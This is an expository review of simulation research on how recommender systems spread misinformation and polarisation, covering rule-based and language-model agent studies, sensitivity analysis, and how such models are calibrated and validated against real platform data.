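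The effect of showing corrections to people who believe a false claim also depends on the rule. Corrections help under assimilation, do nothing under a strong similarity bias, and backfire under repulsion.

In 2017 there was little evidence for choosing between these rules. Flache and colleagues report that many early experiments that seemed to show repulsion had methodological weaknesses, and that newer ones did not consistently find it. They knew of no study that had measured how large a disagreement must be before influence stops or reverses. Hundreds of papers used one of two popular models with a similarity bias, but their authors rarely explained the choice and almost never checked whether the other model would produce different results.

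Researchers can also test a rule indirectly by changing the order in which people meet. With repulsion, people who meet opponents before allies should end up further apart than people who meet allies first, while the order should hardly matter with pure assimilation.

Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, measured the rule directly. They used a weight that covers both assimilation and repulsion:

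w = p × (1 − γ × gap)

Here p is the persuasiveness of the argument and γ is how quickly disagreement weakens it. Influence turns into repulsion when disagreement exceeds 1/γ. The researchers recruited 199 people in the Netherlands through Facebook, showed them posts about development aid and tax deals with multinationals, and recorded their opinions before and after.

On average, people moved towards the argument they had read. The estimated threshold for repulsion was about 80% of the opinion scale (a γ of about 1.25), whereas Flache and colleagues had used 50% to illustrate repulsion. If opinions are spread evenly over the scale, 25% of random pairs differ by more than half of it, but only 4% differ by more than four-fifths. The 80% estimate is uncertain, because letting influence depend on the gap did not improve the statistical model's predictions.

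The researchers then used the measured rule in a simulation of 50 agents, which they ran 10,000 times. Opinions became closer as each agent could hear from more of the population, so less personalisation meant less polarisation. Repulsion was too rare to change this result.

These estimates came from an experiment in which participants read posts written by the researchers. In a second experiment with 272 people, participants read posts written by earlier participants, which is closer to what happens on a platform. Their opinions changed no more than those of a control group that read nothing on the topic. The simulation therefore uses the experiment in which influence was easier to detect. Both experiments concerned political opinions, and people may respond differently to false claims.

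Some results are less sensitive to the rule. In *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, Belkin and Madsen had their agents update beliefs by Bayes' rule, a demanding standard of rationality, and still found that personalisation increased polarisation slightly. Giving agents a taste for novelty made no significant difference. Statistical significance means less in a simulation than in an experiment with people, because a researcher can make almost any difference significant by running the program more times. The size of the effect matters more, and here it was small.

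### Common rules in misinformation models

Simulations of misinformation often use simple rules taken from epidemic models. *Controlling the Misinformation Diffusion in Social Media* (2024) is a typical example. Its agents move between states such as "susceptible" and "believer" at set rates. Such models often assume that one contact can be enough to pass on a false belief, that some people are permanently more gullible than others, and that false content is more engaging than true content.

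A rule that one contact is enough to spread a claim, as it can be for a virus, may not suit misinformation, because people may need to hear a claim from several others before they accept it. Researchers call this complex contagion. Krishna, Shirado and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information*, built a model on this idea and compared it with online experiments. In the experiments, groups of 10 to 60 people faced a simulated disaster while "safe" and "danger" signals spread among them. For the groups of 40, the study found no statistically significant difference between the model and the participants in the time at which signals peaked. This is encouraging, but failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing a match. The result also favours repeated exposure only if a one-contact rule fits the same data worse.

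This distinction can reverse which of two recommenders spreads a false claim more. Suppose recommender A shows the claim once to each of 100 users, and recommender B shows it four times, from four different people, to each of 25 users. If every exposure has a 10% chance of convincing someone, A convinces 10 users on average and B convinces 25 × (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 8.6. If people instead need to hear the claim from three others, A convinces nobody and B convinces all 25. The content-based recommender in the simulation by Jakobsen and colleagues may have done well partly because it concentrated false posts on fewer agents. If agents needed repeated exposure, that concentration could be a disadvantage.

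Krishna and colleagues also let agents stay silent when they think most people disagree with them. A model that counts only people who share a claim misses silent believers and people who know the claim is false but don't dare to say so. In their simulations, when the true information started with agents who were less inclined to censor themselves, the manipulative version spread less, and the true version could even prevail.

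Each agent in the simulation by Jakobsen and colleagues has a level of naivety that never changes, but evidence suggests that experience changes how people judge risks. Krishna and colleagues cite studies showing that people became less unrealistically optimistic about their own safety after the California earthquakes of 1989 and 1994. In their own work, good experiences strengthened a group's optimism, but bad ones weakened it only modestly. A realistic rule would therefore have to let agents learn, and learn more readily from good experiences than from bad ones.

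Susceptibility also depends on the message. In the first experiment by Keijzer, Mäs and Flache, left-wing participants responded more to arguments about harm and fairness, and right-wing participants to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. A single number for naivety cannot represent a person who may be easy to persuade with one wording and hard to persuade with another. A week later, though, taking the wording into account no longer improved the predictions.

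A fixed trait also limits what a simulation can test. If users' naivety never changes, the simulation's design rules out any effect from teaching them to recognise false stories, and methods that restrict what they see will look better in comparison.

Jakobsen and colleagues made false posts 1.5 times as appealing to simulated users as true ones. Share counts from a platform could not confirm this ratio, because a post's shares depend on how many people saw it as well as how appealing they found it. If false posts get 50% more shares, they may be 50% more appealing, or the recommender may have shown them to 50% more people. A modeller who put a ratio taken from share counts into the agent rule and then added a recommender could count the recommender's effect twice. To measure appeal alone, an experimenter would have to show people true and false posts equally often and in random positions.

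False content could also spread further because of who engages with it. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) assumes that people with more extreme views engage more actively, and that the ranking favours items with more clicks. Under these assumptions, rewarding active engagement and personalising the ranking push users towards more extreme and polarised news. The researchers tested this mechanism in experiments with hundreds of people, whose actions changed the rankings. The study is about extremism rather than falsehood, but the same mechanism could help false stories that appeal to the most active users, even if the average user finds them no more interesting than true ones.

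A platform would have to identify and demote false posts if they are more appealing to everyone. If a small group of very active users is responsible for their spread, the platform could instead reduce the weight of each additional reaction from the same person, without judging whether any post is false.

### The case for simple rules

Adding repeated exposure, learning, self-censorship and message wording to one model makes it harder to trace a result to its cause, and each addition brings parameters that someone has to measure. Flache and colleagues quote Macy and Flache's warning to builders of such models: "If you don't know how you grew it, you didn't explain it."

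Simple models make it easier to identify what caused a result. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues changed only the choice rule and the starting item between the two versions of their YouTube model, so there are few possible reasons why extreme content rose in one and stayed below the baseline in the other. In a model with twenty interacting rules, the same changes might have affected the results through any of them. Winecoff and colleagues compare simple simulations to laboratory experiments, which also leave out most of the real world to isolate a cause.

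They object to simulations that differ in many ways at once without fully describing the differences. They compare four studies of "filter bubbles", the idea that recommenders narrow what people see. In simulations by Chaney and colleagues and by Mansoury and colleagues, the feedback loop caused the narrowing. Jiang and colleagues and Aridor and colleagues traced it to users' own preferences and behaviour, and in the model by Aridor and colleagues, recommendations could even prevent it.

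The rules for users may not fully explain why the studies disagree, because the studies also measured different things. Only Jiang and Aridor gave their users biased preferences. But Chaney and colleagues measured how much different users' choices overlap, while Jiang and Aridor mainly measured how much one user's choices narrow over time. When Aridor and colleagues also measured overlap between users, they found, like Chaney and colleagues, that recommendations increased it. A recommender may therefore broaden each person's choices while making different people's choices more alike. The studies also differ in their items, users and recommenders, which prevents a clean comparison of the rules.

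Incomplete documentation adds to the problem. Winecoff and colleagues needed months of trial and error to reproduce the main results of two simulations, even though both papers described their methods in detail. Pappalardo and colleagues count reproducibility among the strengths of simulation because, in principle, anyone can rerun a model from the same starting conditions. To make replication easier, Winecoff and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their code, use standard implementations and report a few shared measures alongside any new ones.

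Simple rules are therefore a good choice if researchers publish them in full and test alternatives. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did publish their code. Researchers can also run a model that small under hundreds of settings with little computing power, so testing only one gives up much of the advantage of simplicity.

### What a sensitivity analysis has to vary

A sensitivity analysis reruns a model under different assumptions to find out which of them the result depends on. The influence rule that Keijzer, Mäs and Flache measured makes a small example. Suppose a population has two camps, and a platform has to choose between a personalised feed, in which the camps never hear from each other, and a mixed feed, in which they exchange views ten times. Persuasiveness p is 0.2, close to the measured value. After each exchange,

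new gap = old gap × (1 − 0.2 × (1 − γ × old gap))

up to a maximum of 1. Under the personalised feed the gap stays as it was. The table shows the gap after ten exchanges under the mixed feed:

| Gap at the start | γ = 1.25 (repulsion beyond 80%) | γ = 1.5 (repulsion beyond 67%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

With a starting gap of 0.60 and a γ of 1.25, the mixed feed brings the camps closer. It still does so if only γ rises to 1.5 or only the starting gap rises to 0.75, so a researcher who varied one assumption at a time would call the result robust. But raising both together drives the camps as far apart as possible. Both changes are plausible. When Keijzer, Mäs and Flache asked participants again a week later, the estimated threshold for repulsion was 73% rather than 80%, with a wide margin of error.

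Averaging the four cases would also hide the reversal. The mean gap falls from 0.68 to 0.54, which suggests that mixed feeds help, even though they do the most harm where the camps are already far apart. A useful report would say when the conclusion changes. In this example, mixing the feed helps only if the starting gap is smaller than 1/γ.

For a simulation of misinformation, the analysis should test different rules as well as different numerical parameters, for instance by comparing random choice with choice by preference, or one contact with several. The network, the starting posts and the outcome measure can matter just as much, as earlier sections showed. Each setting also needs repeated runs with different random numbers, so that chance differences aren't mistaken for effects of the assumptions.

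The number of runs grows quickly with the number of parameters varied. Jakobsen and colleagues could vary the head start of false posts, the duration of an infection, the activity of bots, the number of followers and the share of false posts at the start. Three values for each of these five parameters give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Running each combination 20 times with each of five recommenders takes 24,300 runs. If this is too many, a researcher can run a random sample of the combinations, which still tests the assumptions in combination.

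The most useful results to report would be how often the popularity-based recommender remains the worst, and how small the head start for false posts can be before another recommender becomes the worst. The analysis should also state the range tested for each parameter and the evidence for that range, because a narrow range can make almost any finding look robust. For example, varying the head start only from 1.4 to 1.6 would not test the case in which false posts have no advantage.

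## Do agents driven by language models behave more like people?

A modeller can describe each simulated user to a large language model and ask what that user would do, instead of writing a rule for how users choose. These agents can react to a post's content. In tests so far, they have liked and commented on posts about as often as people do, but they have been more reluctant to engage with false news and more easily swayed by what others do.

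### From a rule to a prompt

At each step, the program assembles a prompt that contains a persona, a memory of earlier steps and the agent's current feed. The language model outputs one or more actions from a fixed list, such as liking or reposting, and the program carries them out. The network, the recommender and the schedule can be ordinary code.

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave each of 15,000 agents a name, age, gender and level of education. At each of 20 steps, an agent received 40 real tweets and a record of up to five earlier steps. It then decided in a single reply which posts to like, comment on or repost, and which authors to follow.

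The main gain from using language models is that agents can respond to a post's wording. In the simulation by Jakobsen and colleagues, a post is a list of topics with a true or false label, so two false posts of the same age on the same topic are interchangeable. A language-model agent can respond differently to a crude and a persuasive version of the same claim. It can also respond to a correction attached to the claim, so the modeller doesn't have to guess a number for the correction's effect.

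One drawback is that researchers cannot directly observe why an agent acted as it did, and asking the agent does not settle the question. In *MOSAIC*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) asked agents to explain their actions. They found that 78% of the explanations for ignoring a post were positive in tone, as were 13.5% of the explanations for flagging one.

Agents driven by language models also take a long time to simulate. In Larooij and Törnberg's *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), each run of 500 agents over 10,000 steps took several hours. At three hours a run, the sensitivity analysis of 24,300 runs outlined in the previous section would take one machine more than eight years.

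The wording of the prompt is a modelling assumption. Zhong, Japkowicz and colleagues (2025), in *A parameter-free model for the online spread of far-right messages*, told GPT-4 to pretend to be a person of a given age, race, sex and education, with a political opinion between −10 (far right) and 10 (far left). The prompt then showed a message and asked for the person's new opinion. Without the instruction to pretend, the model replied that it could not have opinions. Describing the sender as a friend or peer risked making the model trust the message too much, so the researchers removed the description. Their program also repeats the question until the answer is within two points of the agent's current opinion. This limit is a parameter, although the title calls the model parameter-free, and it prevents sudden large changes of opinion.

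Results also depend on which language model the researcher uses. In similar runs by Liu and colleagues without any fact-checking, agents driven by DeepSeek-V3 wrote 3,968 comments on true posts and shared them 14 times. Agents driven by GPT-4o wrote 193 comments and shared true posts 84 times. Which population appears more active therefore depends on whether a study counts comments or shares.

### False news in MOSAIC

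MOSAIC is a simulated network that starts with 50 agents and adds up to two more at each of 40 steps. A few agents have many followers and most have few. The program adds news posts throughout the run, 10% of them false, and agents can like, share or comment on them. Posts that attract engagement become more visible, which imitates a recommender.

Liu and colleagues compared four conditions:

- With no fact-checking, agents simply react to their feeds.
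- With community fact-checking, they can also attach notes to misleading posts and rate each other's notes, as on X.
- With third-party fact-checking, a separate language model reviews five posts per step and removes those it judges false with at least 90% confidence.
- The hybrid condition combines the two, and lowers the confidence needed to 70% for posts that have notes.

False news did not spread faster than true news in any condition. The researchers contrast this with studies of people, which have commonly found that false news spreads faster and further. The result holds after allowing for the smaller number of false posts. Without fact-checking, the average true post received about 4.8 times as much engagement from DeepSeek agents as the average false post, and a little over three times as much from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents.

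Liu and colleagues suggest two causes. The agents may pass over claims they are unsure of, and developers train commercial models to avoid harmful or misleading content. A researcher can give such a model the persona of a conspiracy theorist, but the training may still affect what it shares.

The choice of news could also explain part of the gap. The false stories came from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and predated 20 December 2024. The true ones came from major outlets between 31 January and 28 February 2025, with a preference for popular non-political articles. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, so its training data may have included some of the false claims and their debunkings, but none of the true articles. The two sets also differ in subject and style. A fairer test would match true and false stories by topic and date and use only news that appeared after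 the model's training ended.

### Did fact-checking work?

Liu and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of fact-checking suppress misinformation and increase engagement with true posts. Their totals support the second claim better than the first. This table gives the number of likes, shares and comments on false posts, with their percentage of all engagement in brackets:

| Model behind the agents | No fact-checking | Community | Third party | Hybrid |
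|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 (2.3%) | 125 (1.3%) | 736 (4.8%) | 395 (2.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 12 (3.4%) | 35 (3.0%) | 374 (5.1%) | 249 (3.4%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 (3.3%) | 0 (0%) | 349 (2.5%) | 12 (0.1%) |

Third-party fact-checking increased engagement with false posts under all three models because agents became far more active overall. With GPT-4o agents, third-party checking raised the false posts' share of engagement, and the other methods made little difference to it. Only the results with Claude agents clearly support the hybrid method.

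It isn't clear why agents became more active. The researchers suggest that agents hold back when they are uncertain, and that fact-checking reassures them. But in the third-party run with Claude agents, engagement with true posts rose from 1,120 to 13,508 even though the fact-checker correctly identified no false posts, so removing falsehoods cannot have caused the increase. A change in the prompt might have caused it. It might also be due to chance, since the published totals don't include any measure of variation between runs.

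### The comparison with 204 people

Liu and colleagues also tested their agents against human behaviour. They surveyed 204 people about their backgrounds, values and habits, and built one agent from each person's answers. The people and the agents then reacted to the same 30 posts.

On average, people gave each post 2.17 more likes than the agents did, and agents wrote 1.87 more comments. Neither difference was statistically significant. People also shared each post 0.80 more times, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.04). The researchers conclude that the agents closely mirror human engagement.

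The evidence is weaker than that. Failing to find a difference does not show that two groups behave alike, and the one difference the test found was in sharing, the action that spreads a post. The main test compares averages, so the agents could pass it even if each one liked different posts from the person it was copying. Only 10% of the posts were false, which is too few to say much about how people and agents differ on misinformation.

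### Six attempts to repair a simulated platform

Larooij and Törnberg used language-model agents to test changes to a platform's design. They measured political polarisation and the distribution of attention, but did not record whether any post was false.

One simulation used GPT-4o-mini to run 500 agents with personas based on respondents to a large US election survey. Agents could write a post about a news headline, repost another post or follow another user. Each feed held ten posts, five from accounts the agent followed and five from other accounts, and the selection favoured posts that had been reposted often.

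The platform became highly segregated and unequal. Its E–I index, which compares links between political groups with links inside them, averaged −0.84, so about 92% of links stayed inside a group. The Gini coefficient, where 1 is complete inequality, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. More partisan users tended to have slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

The researchers then made six changes, each in a more extreme form than a real platform would be likely to adopt. The last two columns show the highest numbers of followers and reposts, averaged over five runs:

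| Change | What it does | Most followers | Most reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 203 | 243 |
| Chronological feed | Shows the newest posts from strangers, not the most popular | 56 | 57 |
| Downplay dominant posts | Favours posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 |
| Boost the other side | Favours posts by political opponents | 188 | 181 |
| Bridging | Favours posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 |
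| Hide statistics | Removes follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 |
| Hide biographies | Removes profiles when agents choose whom to follow | 192 | 200 |

The chronological feed spread attention most evenly, cutting the Gini coefficients to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts. It broke the feedback loop between visibility and popularity, but it did not reduce political segregation, and it strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background. Bridging was the only change that substantially weakened the link between partisanship and influence. It lowered segregation a little, to an index of −0.74, but concentrated attention on a small set of high-scoring posts.

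They conclude that segregation, inequality and the prominence of partisans can arise without any recommendation algorithm. Their base platform can't show this, because a simple popularity-based recommender supplied half of every feed. In the chronological version, which is better evidence, segregation and the partisan advantage persisted, but much of the inequality disappeared.

The segregation may partly come from the language model. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Chang and colleagues that language models overestimate how strongly people connect with their political allies. Larooij and Törnberg found the same broad patterns with two other language models, so a quirk of GPT-4o-mini is a less likely explanation, but all three models could share a bias.

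Simulations that vary personalisation directly can be very small. In *Towards Recommender Systems LLMs Playground (RecSysLLMsP)*, Bojić, Dodevska and colleagues (2024) compared feeds that matched, partly matched or contradicted an agent's interests, and found that agents engaged most with matching feeds. They wrote 22 personas but analysed only three, which is enough to demonstrate the software but too few to support conclusions about a population.

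### Models fitted to real messages

A simulation can account for a post's text without using a language model. *Simulating Misinformation Diffusion on Social Media Through CoNVaI* (Rodríguez-García, Centeno and Rodrigo, IJCAI 2025) adds text analysis to an epidemic-style model. An agent's chance of replying depends on how new a message's wording is compared with messages from the previous six hours, and on a statistical prediction of when the message will draw engagement. Whether the agent then agrees or disagrees depends partly on the sender's influence.

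They tested the model on Twitter conversations about a shooting in Ottawa, after training its text components on other news events from 2014 and 2015. For each minute, they compared the simulated numbers of people supporting and denying a story with the real numbers. They then divided the typical error by the range of the real numbers, so a score of 0.18 means an error of about 18% of that range.

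| Median error | Text-based model | Older model without text |
|---|---|---|
| People supporting the story | 0.11 | 6.5 |
| People denying the story | 3.0 | 35,406 |
| Combined | 0.18 | 188.5 |

The combined error fell about a thousandfold, but this figure exaggerates the improvement. No test conversation had more than nine people denying the story, and dividing the older model's overcount of deniers by such a small range inflates its error. The error for people supporting the story, who drive the spread, fell about sixtyfold, which is still a large gain. In the older model, stories reached most of the network, whereas most real users who see a story never respond.

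Rodríguez-García and colleagues tried several settings on the test conversations and reported the best, so the error on a new event would probably be higher. The test also covers only one event, and it does not separate the benefit of reading the text from the benefit of other changes to the model, such as letting agents read a message without replying.

Zhong and colleagues did not compare their far-right model, presented at the ICCS 2025 conference, with observed spread, so it has no comparable figure. Right-leaning agents post messages taken from Truth Social, the platform that Donald Trump launched, and their followers adjust their opinions. Agents don't reshare what they read. The average opinion of 200 agents moved from near zero to about −2.25 within 20 steps, although some agents stayed far to the left. The researchers expect this to overstate real change because they assigned personas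 to network positions at random, which gave left-wing agents far-right accounts to follow.

GPT-4's estimates of how different groups vote had an average error of about six percentage points when checked against two surveys. This check tests the agents' starting opinions but not how a message changes them.

### A hundred thousand agents

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate covert influence campaigns, including one run with 100,000 ordinary users and 10,000 campaign accounts. That run shows that the software works at this scale, but the evidence on changes in belief comes from smaller experiments with 10,000 users and 1,000 campaign accounts, each repeated 13 times with and without the campaign.

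The agents' language model, Gemma 4, does not decide whether a user is persuaded. It rates each post that a user sees for relevance, direction, persuasiveness and confidence. A fixed formula then changes the user's belief, which lies on a scale from 0 to 10:

change = persuasiveness × trust in source × user's weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

With invented values of 0.5 for persuasiveness, 0.6 for trust, 0.8 for confidence, 0.1 for the update rate and 1 for the rest, one post moves a belief by 0.024 points. Doubling the update rate doubles the movement.

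Compared with runs without a campaign, trust in Russia rose by 0.130 points, support for eating insects rose by 0.132 and trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. All three changes were statistically significant. But the formula has no term for backlash, so a relevant post can only push users in the direction it argues for. Once campaign posts reach enough users, some movement in the intended direction is almost guaranteed, and its size depends on settings the researchers chose. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They present the system as a way to make assumptions explicit and trace each change in belief to the post that caused it.

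### Do agents follow the crowd more than people do?

Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Corvinus University of Budapest compared five language models with people in a study published in *npj Complexity* on 6 November 2026. The Russian newspaper Век described the comparison that month in *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях*.

The researchers reused two experiments with human participants. In one, 277 people judged energy policies after learning how many others supported them. In the other, 284 people decided whether to switch to a messaging app that some of their contacts already used. Given the same tasks, the language models generally needed fewer examples of other people's choices than the participants did before conforming.

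Feng, Hitz and colleagues then used these responses in simulations on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers. As they replaced more people with AI agents, the behaviour spread further. The experiments concerned policies and apps, so the results may not apply to false claims.

If they do, the difference could reverse a comparison of recommenders. In the previous section's example, people needed to hear a claim from several others before they believed it. A recommender that showed the claim once to each of 100 users convinced nobody, while one that showed it repeatedly to 25 users convinced them all. With agents that believe the claim after hearing it once, the first recommender would convince all 100 users and look four times as harmful as the second.

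Other research suggests that language models generally tend to conform. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, studied how groups of agents reach agreement by following the majority. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that two follow-up papers found signs that the same mechanism can lead models to adopt wrong answers. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can magnify or overturn the preferences of individual models, and that the effect changes unpredictably with the number of agents. Checking agents one at a time, as in the comparison with 204 people, would therefore miss some errors that appear in a network.

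Agents that conform too much and are reluctant to engage with false news may ignore a false post that nobody has endorsed, then accept it too readily once a few others have endorsed it. The two biases therefore do not simply cancel out. A simulation could understate how often false stories start to spread but overstate how widely the successful ones spread.

### Personas and position in the feed

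Language models can turn a demographic description into a stereotype. In the test by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4 put 65% of men and 32% of women on the political right, a gap of 33 points, while the two voter surveys found gaps of 6 and 10. But GPT-4 understated the gap between voters with a postgraduate degree and those with no more than a high-school education, which was 15 points in the simulation and 22 to 24 in the surveys.

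Personas may also change agents' behavior too little. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, agents at the education level that interacted most with news did so only about 21% more than agents at the level that interacted least. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models give less varied answers than people do. If a small minority of people shares most misinformation, a simulation made up of moderate agents would leave that minority out.

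Language models may also respond differently from people to the order of posts, which a recommender controls. Li and colleagues found that 70% of engagement in unaltered feeds went to the first three of 40 posts. Moving two news posts close to the top raised engagement with news from 0.227 to 1.618 actions per step, about sevenfold. People also favour the top of a feed, but they do so because they scroll and stop. A language model receives the whole list at once and is known to treat parts of a long prompt unevenly, so the simulation may exaggerate the effect of ranking. A researcher could check this by listing the posts in random order and stating each one's rank in words.

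Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Even Li and colleagues, writing in November 2026, used GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may imitate people better, but they are also trained on more recent news and may have had more safety training, so they could be even less likely to spread falsehoods.

### The argument over validation

According to *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), Larooij and Törnberg's review covers at least 35 simulators that aim to imitate people. The review's final version, published in 2026, calls validation the central challenge, and *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) refers to a "validation crisis". Many studies ask human raters whether the agents seem plausible, or compare overall statistics, but neither method shows that an agent behaves like the person it represents. Meanwhile, a search for "LLM social simulation" at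 the end of March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone.

Some critics want stricter rules, such as the robustness audits called for in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) offers a common test by rebuilding published experiments and running them on agents instead of people. Current agents failed to match human behaviour in specific ways that the test can identify.

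Defenders of the method reply that a simulation can be useful without copying individuals. Larooij and Törnberg, who are also among its main critics, aimed only to reproduce broad patterns known from real platforms, and call their findings a starting point for further research. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, Rathje and colleagues (2024) studied 33,299 chatbots on a simulated network and found that they formed communities around shared languages. English-speaking bots also formed communities around similar content. This resembles the human tendency to associate with similar people, although the bots might have grouped by language simply because they can respond only to text they understand.

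Researchers can also design simulations to avoid some of the known problems. For *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), researchers checked that personas differed, avoided prompts that suggest an outcome, and never told agents they were in an experiment. One condition of the simulation also used population statistics from real people.

The strongest argument for using these agents is that they can predict the results of experiments on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists a study in which GPT-4's predictions of treatment effects correlated with the real effects at 0.85 to 0.94. Such a high correlation suggests that language models can help researchers choose which designs to test on people. However, the correlation would be just as high if every predicted effect were twice as large, and predicting the result of an experiment is a different task from simulating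 thousands of users who influence each other.

Li and colleagues added two or four news posts to each simulated feed of 40 and compared the result with a field experiment on YouTube by Yu and colleagues. For each extra percentage point of news in the feed, news's share of the agents' engagement rose by 1.33 points with two added posts and 1.11 with four. The corresponding increase in the human experiment was 1.36 points, measured as a share of videos watched.

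The apparently close match provides little evidence about whether the agents chose as people do. Agents that clicked at random would score about 1.00, since news would then receive the same share of clicks as it has of the feed, and the result with four added posts is closer to that score than to the human figure. Li and colleagues propose a harder test, in which researchers publish a simulation's predictions before running the experiment on real users.

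## How is a simulation fitted to real data, and what does a good fit prove?

Few modellers can compare their results with an experiment on real users. Most of those who use real data have only a record of what people posted and shared. They calibrate the model to that record and should then validate it on separate evidence. Several of the studies below report only how well the model fits the same record, and call that validation.

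### Calibration, step by step

The simulator by Verdolotti and colleagues is a good example because they did most of the steps openly. Their dataset, VaccinItaly, contains 819,952 posts and reshares about COVID-19 vaccines by 74,234 Twitter users, from December 2020 to November 2021.

1. Choose target features. No simulation can reproduce every post, so the researcher picks summary features, such as the size of cascades, the delay before the first reshare or the share of posts that get no response. Verdolotti and colleagues chose percentiles of user activity, daily totals, and how strongly one day's activity predicts the next days'.
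2. Choose the free parameters. Eight numbers control activity in this model. Four determine how unevenly users share it out and four how it drifts over time.
3. Define an error. The researchers combined the misses on all the targets into one number. How much each target counts is a judgement, and a different weighting can lead to different parameters.
4. Search. Trying ten values for each of eight parameters would take 100 million runs. The researchers instead used an algorithm that tries a batch of random settings and draws the next batch closer to the best ones. The quality of posts involved fewer parameters, so they could simply test 5,040 combinations.
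5. Test the model on data held back from the search, for instance by fitting it to the first eight months and predicting the rest. Verdolotti and colleagues used the same months throughout, but some of their tests concern features outside the fit.

The averages over 50 runs came out as follows:

| Feature | Real data | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts, as a share of all actions | 54.7% | 57.7% |
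| Items that anyone reshared | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Inequality of activity (Gini coefficient) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Actions by the median user | 1 | 3.0 |
| Actions by a user at the 90th percentile | 14 | 21.5 |

The simulated users are more active than the users in the real dataset. The researchers attribute this to the dataset containing only tweets with certain keywords, while the simulation records everything. That may be right, but they fitted the model to this same incomplete dataset, so the mismatch also suggests that the model's eight parameters could not match every target at once.

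In a stronger test, the researchers ranked users by four methods for finding spreaders of low-quality content, deleted them one by one from the real record and the simulated ones, and tracked how much low-quality resharing remained. The real and simulated curves fell at similar rates under all four methods. The researchers had not fitted the model to these curves, so the agreement is a form of validation, although it comes from the same dataset.

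Verdolotti and colleagues then simulated a platform banning five top-ranked accounts partway through a run. With their best ranking method, deleting the accounts from a finished run lowered the average daily share of low-quality content by 7.5 percentage points. Banning them during the run lowered it by only 5.9 points, because the remaining users reshared other low-quality posts. The researchers had no real ban to compare this with, so their validation supports the model's predictions about who spreads low-quality content, but not about how other users react to a ban.

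### Three ways to estimate a parameter

Suppose a platform shows each of ten false posts to 50 users, who share them 20 times in total. The modeller assumes that everyone who sees a post shares it with the same probability p, and wants to know p.

The first method is to match summary statistics. The model's expected total is 10 × 50 × p, which equals 20 when p = 0.04. A larger model has no such formula, so the researcher runs the program at many settings and keeps the one whose statistics come closest to the real data, as Verdolotti and colleagues did.

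Likelihood-based estimation asks how probable the observed data would be under each value of p:

L(p) = C(500, 20) × p^20 × (1 − p)^480

The probability of the data is also highest at p = 0.04, but the formula shows how plausible other values are. Compared with p = 0.04, the data would be 46% as probable if p were 0.03, 14% as probable if it were 0.06, and 2% as probable if it were 0.02. The drawback is that this method needs an explicit formula. For a model with feeds, a network and a recommender that retrains, the formula would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of views and choices that could have produced the record, which is infeasible for thousands of users.

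Approximate Bayesian computation replaces the formula with repeated simulation. The researcher draws p at random from a plausible range, say 0 to 0.10, runs the model, and keeps that p only if the simulated total is close to the real one, say between 18 and 22. About one draw in ten is kept here, and 95% of the kept values lie between roughly 0.025 and 0.06. The researcher can then run predictions with all the kept values and see how much they differ. The method is approximate because it accepts totals that are only close to the real one, and Bayesian because the result depends partly on the range the researcher considered plausible at the start.

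All three methods find the best p for the rule, whether or not the rule is right. With p = 0.04, a post has a 0.96^50 = 13% chance of getting no shares, so one or two of the ten posts should get none. If six of the real posts got none, the rule is almost certainly wrong, even though it matches the total exactly. One fix is to assume that viewers share four of the posts 10% of the time and never share the other six. The model then matches both the total and the number of posts with no shares. But it now has two parameters (how many posts get shared at all, and how often viewers share them) adjusted to fit two features, so a match was almost guaranteed. Testing the model requires either a feature that wasn't used to fit it, such as the number of shares the most popular post got, or a new set of posts.

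### A test on later posts

In *Digital cloning of online social networks for language-sensitive agent-based modeling of misinformation*, Puri, Hassler and colleagues (2024) held back data to test their simulation. They built a copy of a network of about 10,000 Twitter users around one viral post about a vaccine conspiracy. Using tweets from February to mid-April 2021, they trained a machine-learning model to predict whether a follower would retweet a post. They then simulated how posts from the following three and a half months would spread and compared the results with what had happened.

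For about 10,000 posts by many authors, the simulated and real reshare rates had a correlation of 0.81 on a logarithmic scale. For about 1,000 posts by a single author, the correlation was only about 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The model could therefore predict whose posts would be reshared more, but could barely predict which of one person's posts would be. A researcher who wants to know whether a false post spreads more than a true one needs a model that can predict differences between posts by the same person.

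The correlation of 0.81 between simulated and real reshares may overstate how well the model fits. Puri and colleagues divided both counts by the author's number of followers. An author with 100,000 followers will therefore tend to have a low rate in both the simulation and the real data, and an author with 100 followers a high one, which produces a correlation even if the model predicts nothing else. They also stopped each simulation after the first round of reshares to save computing time, so the comparison doesn't test long cascades.

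### Three models by Gausen, Luk and Guo

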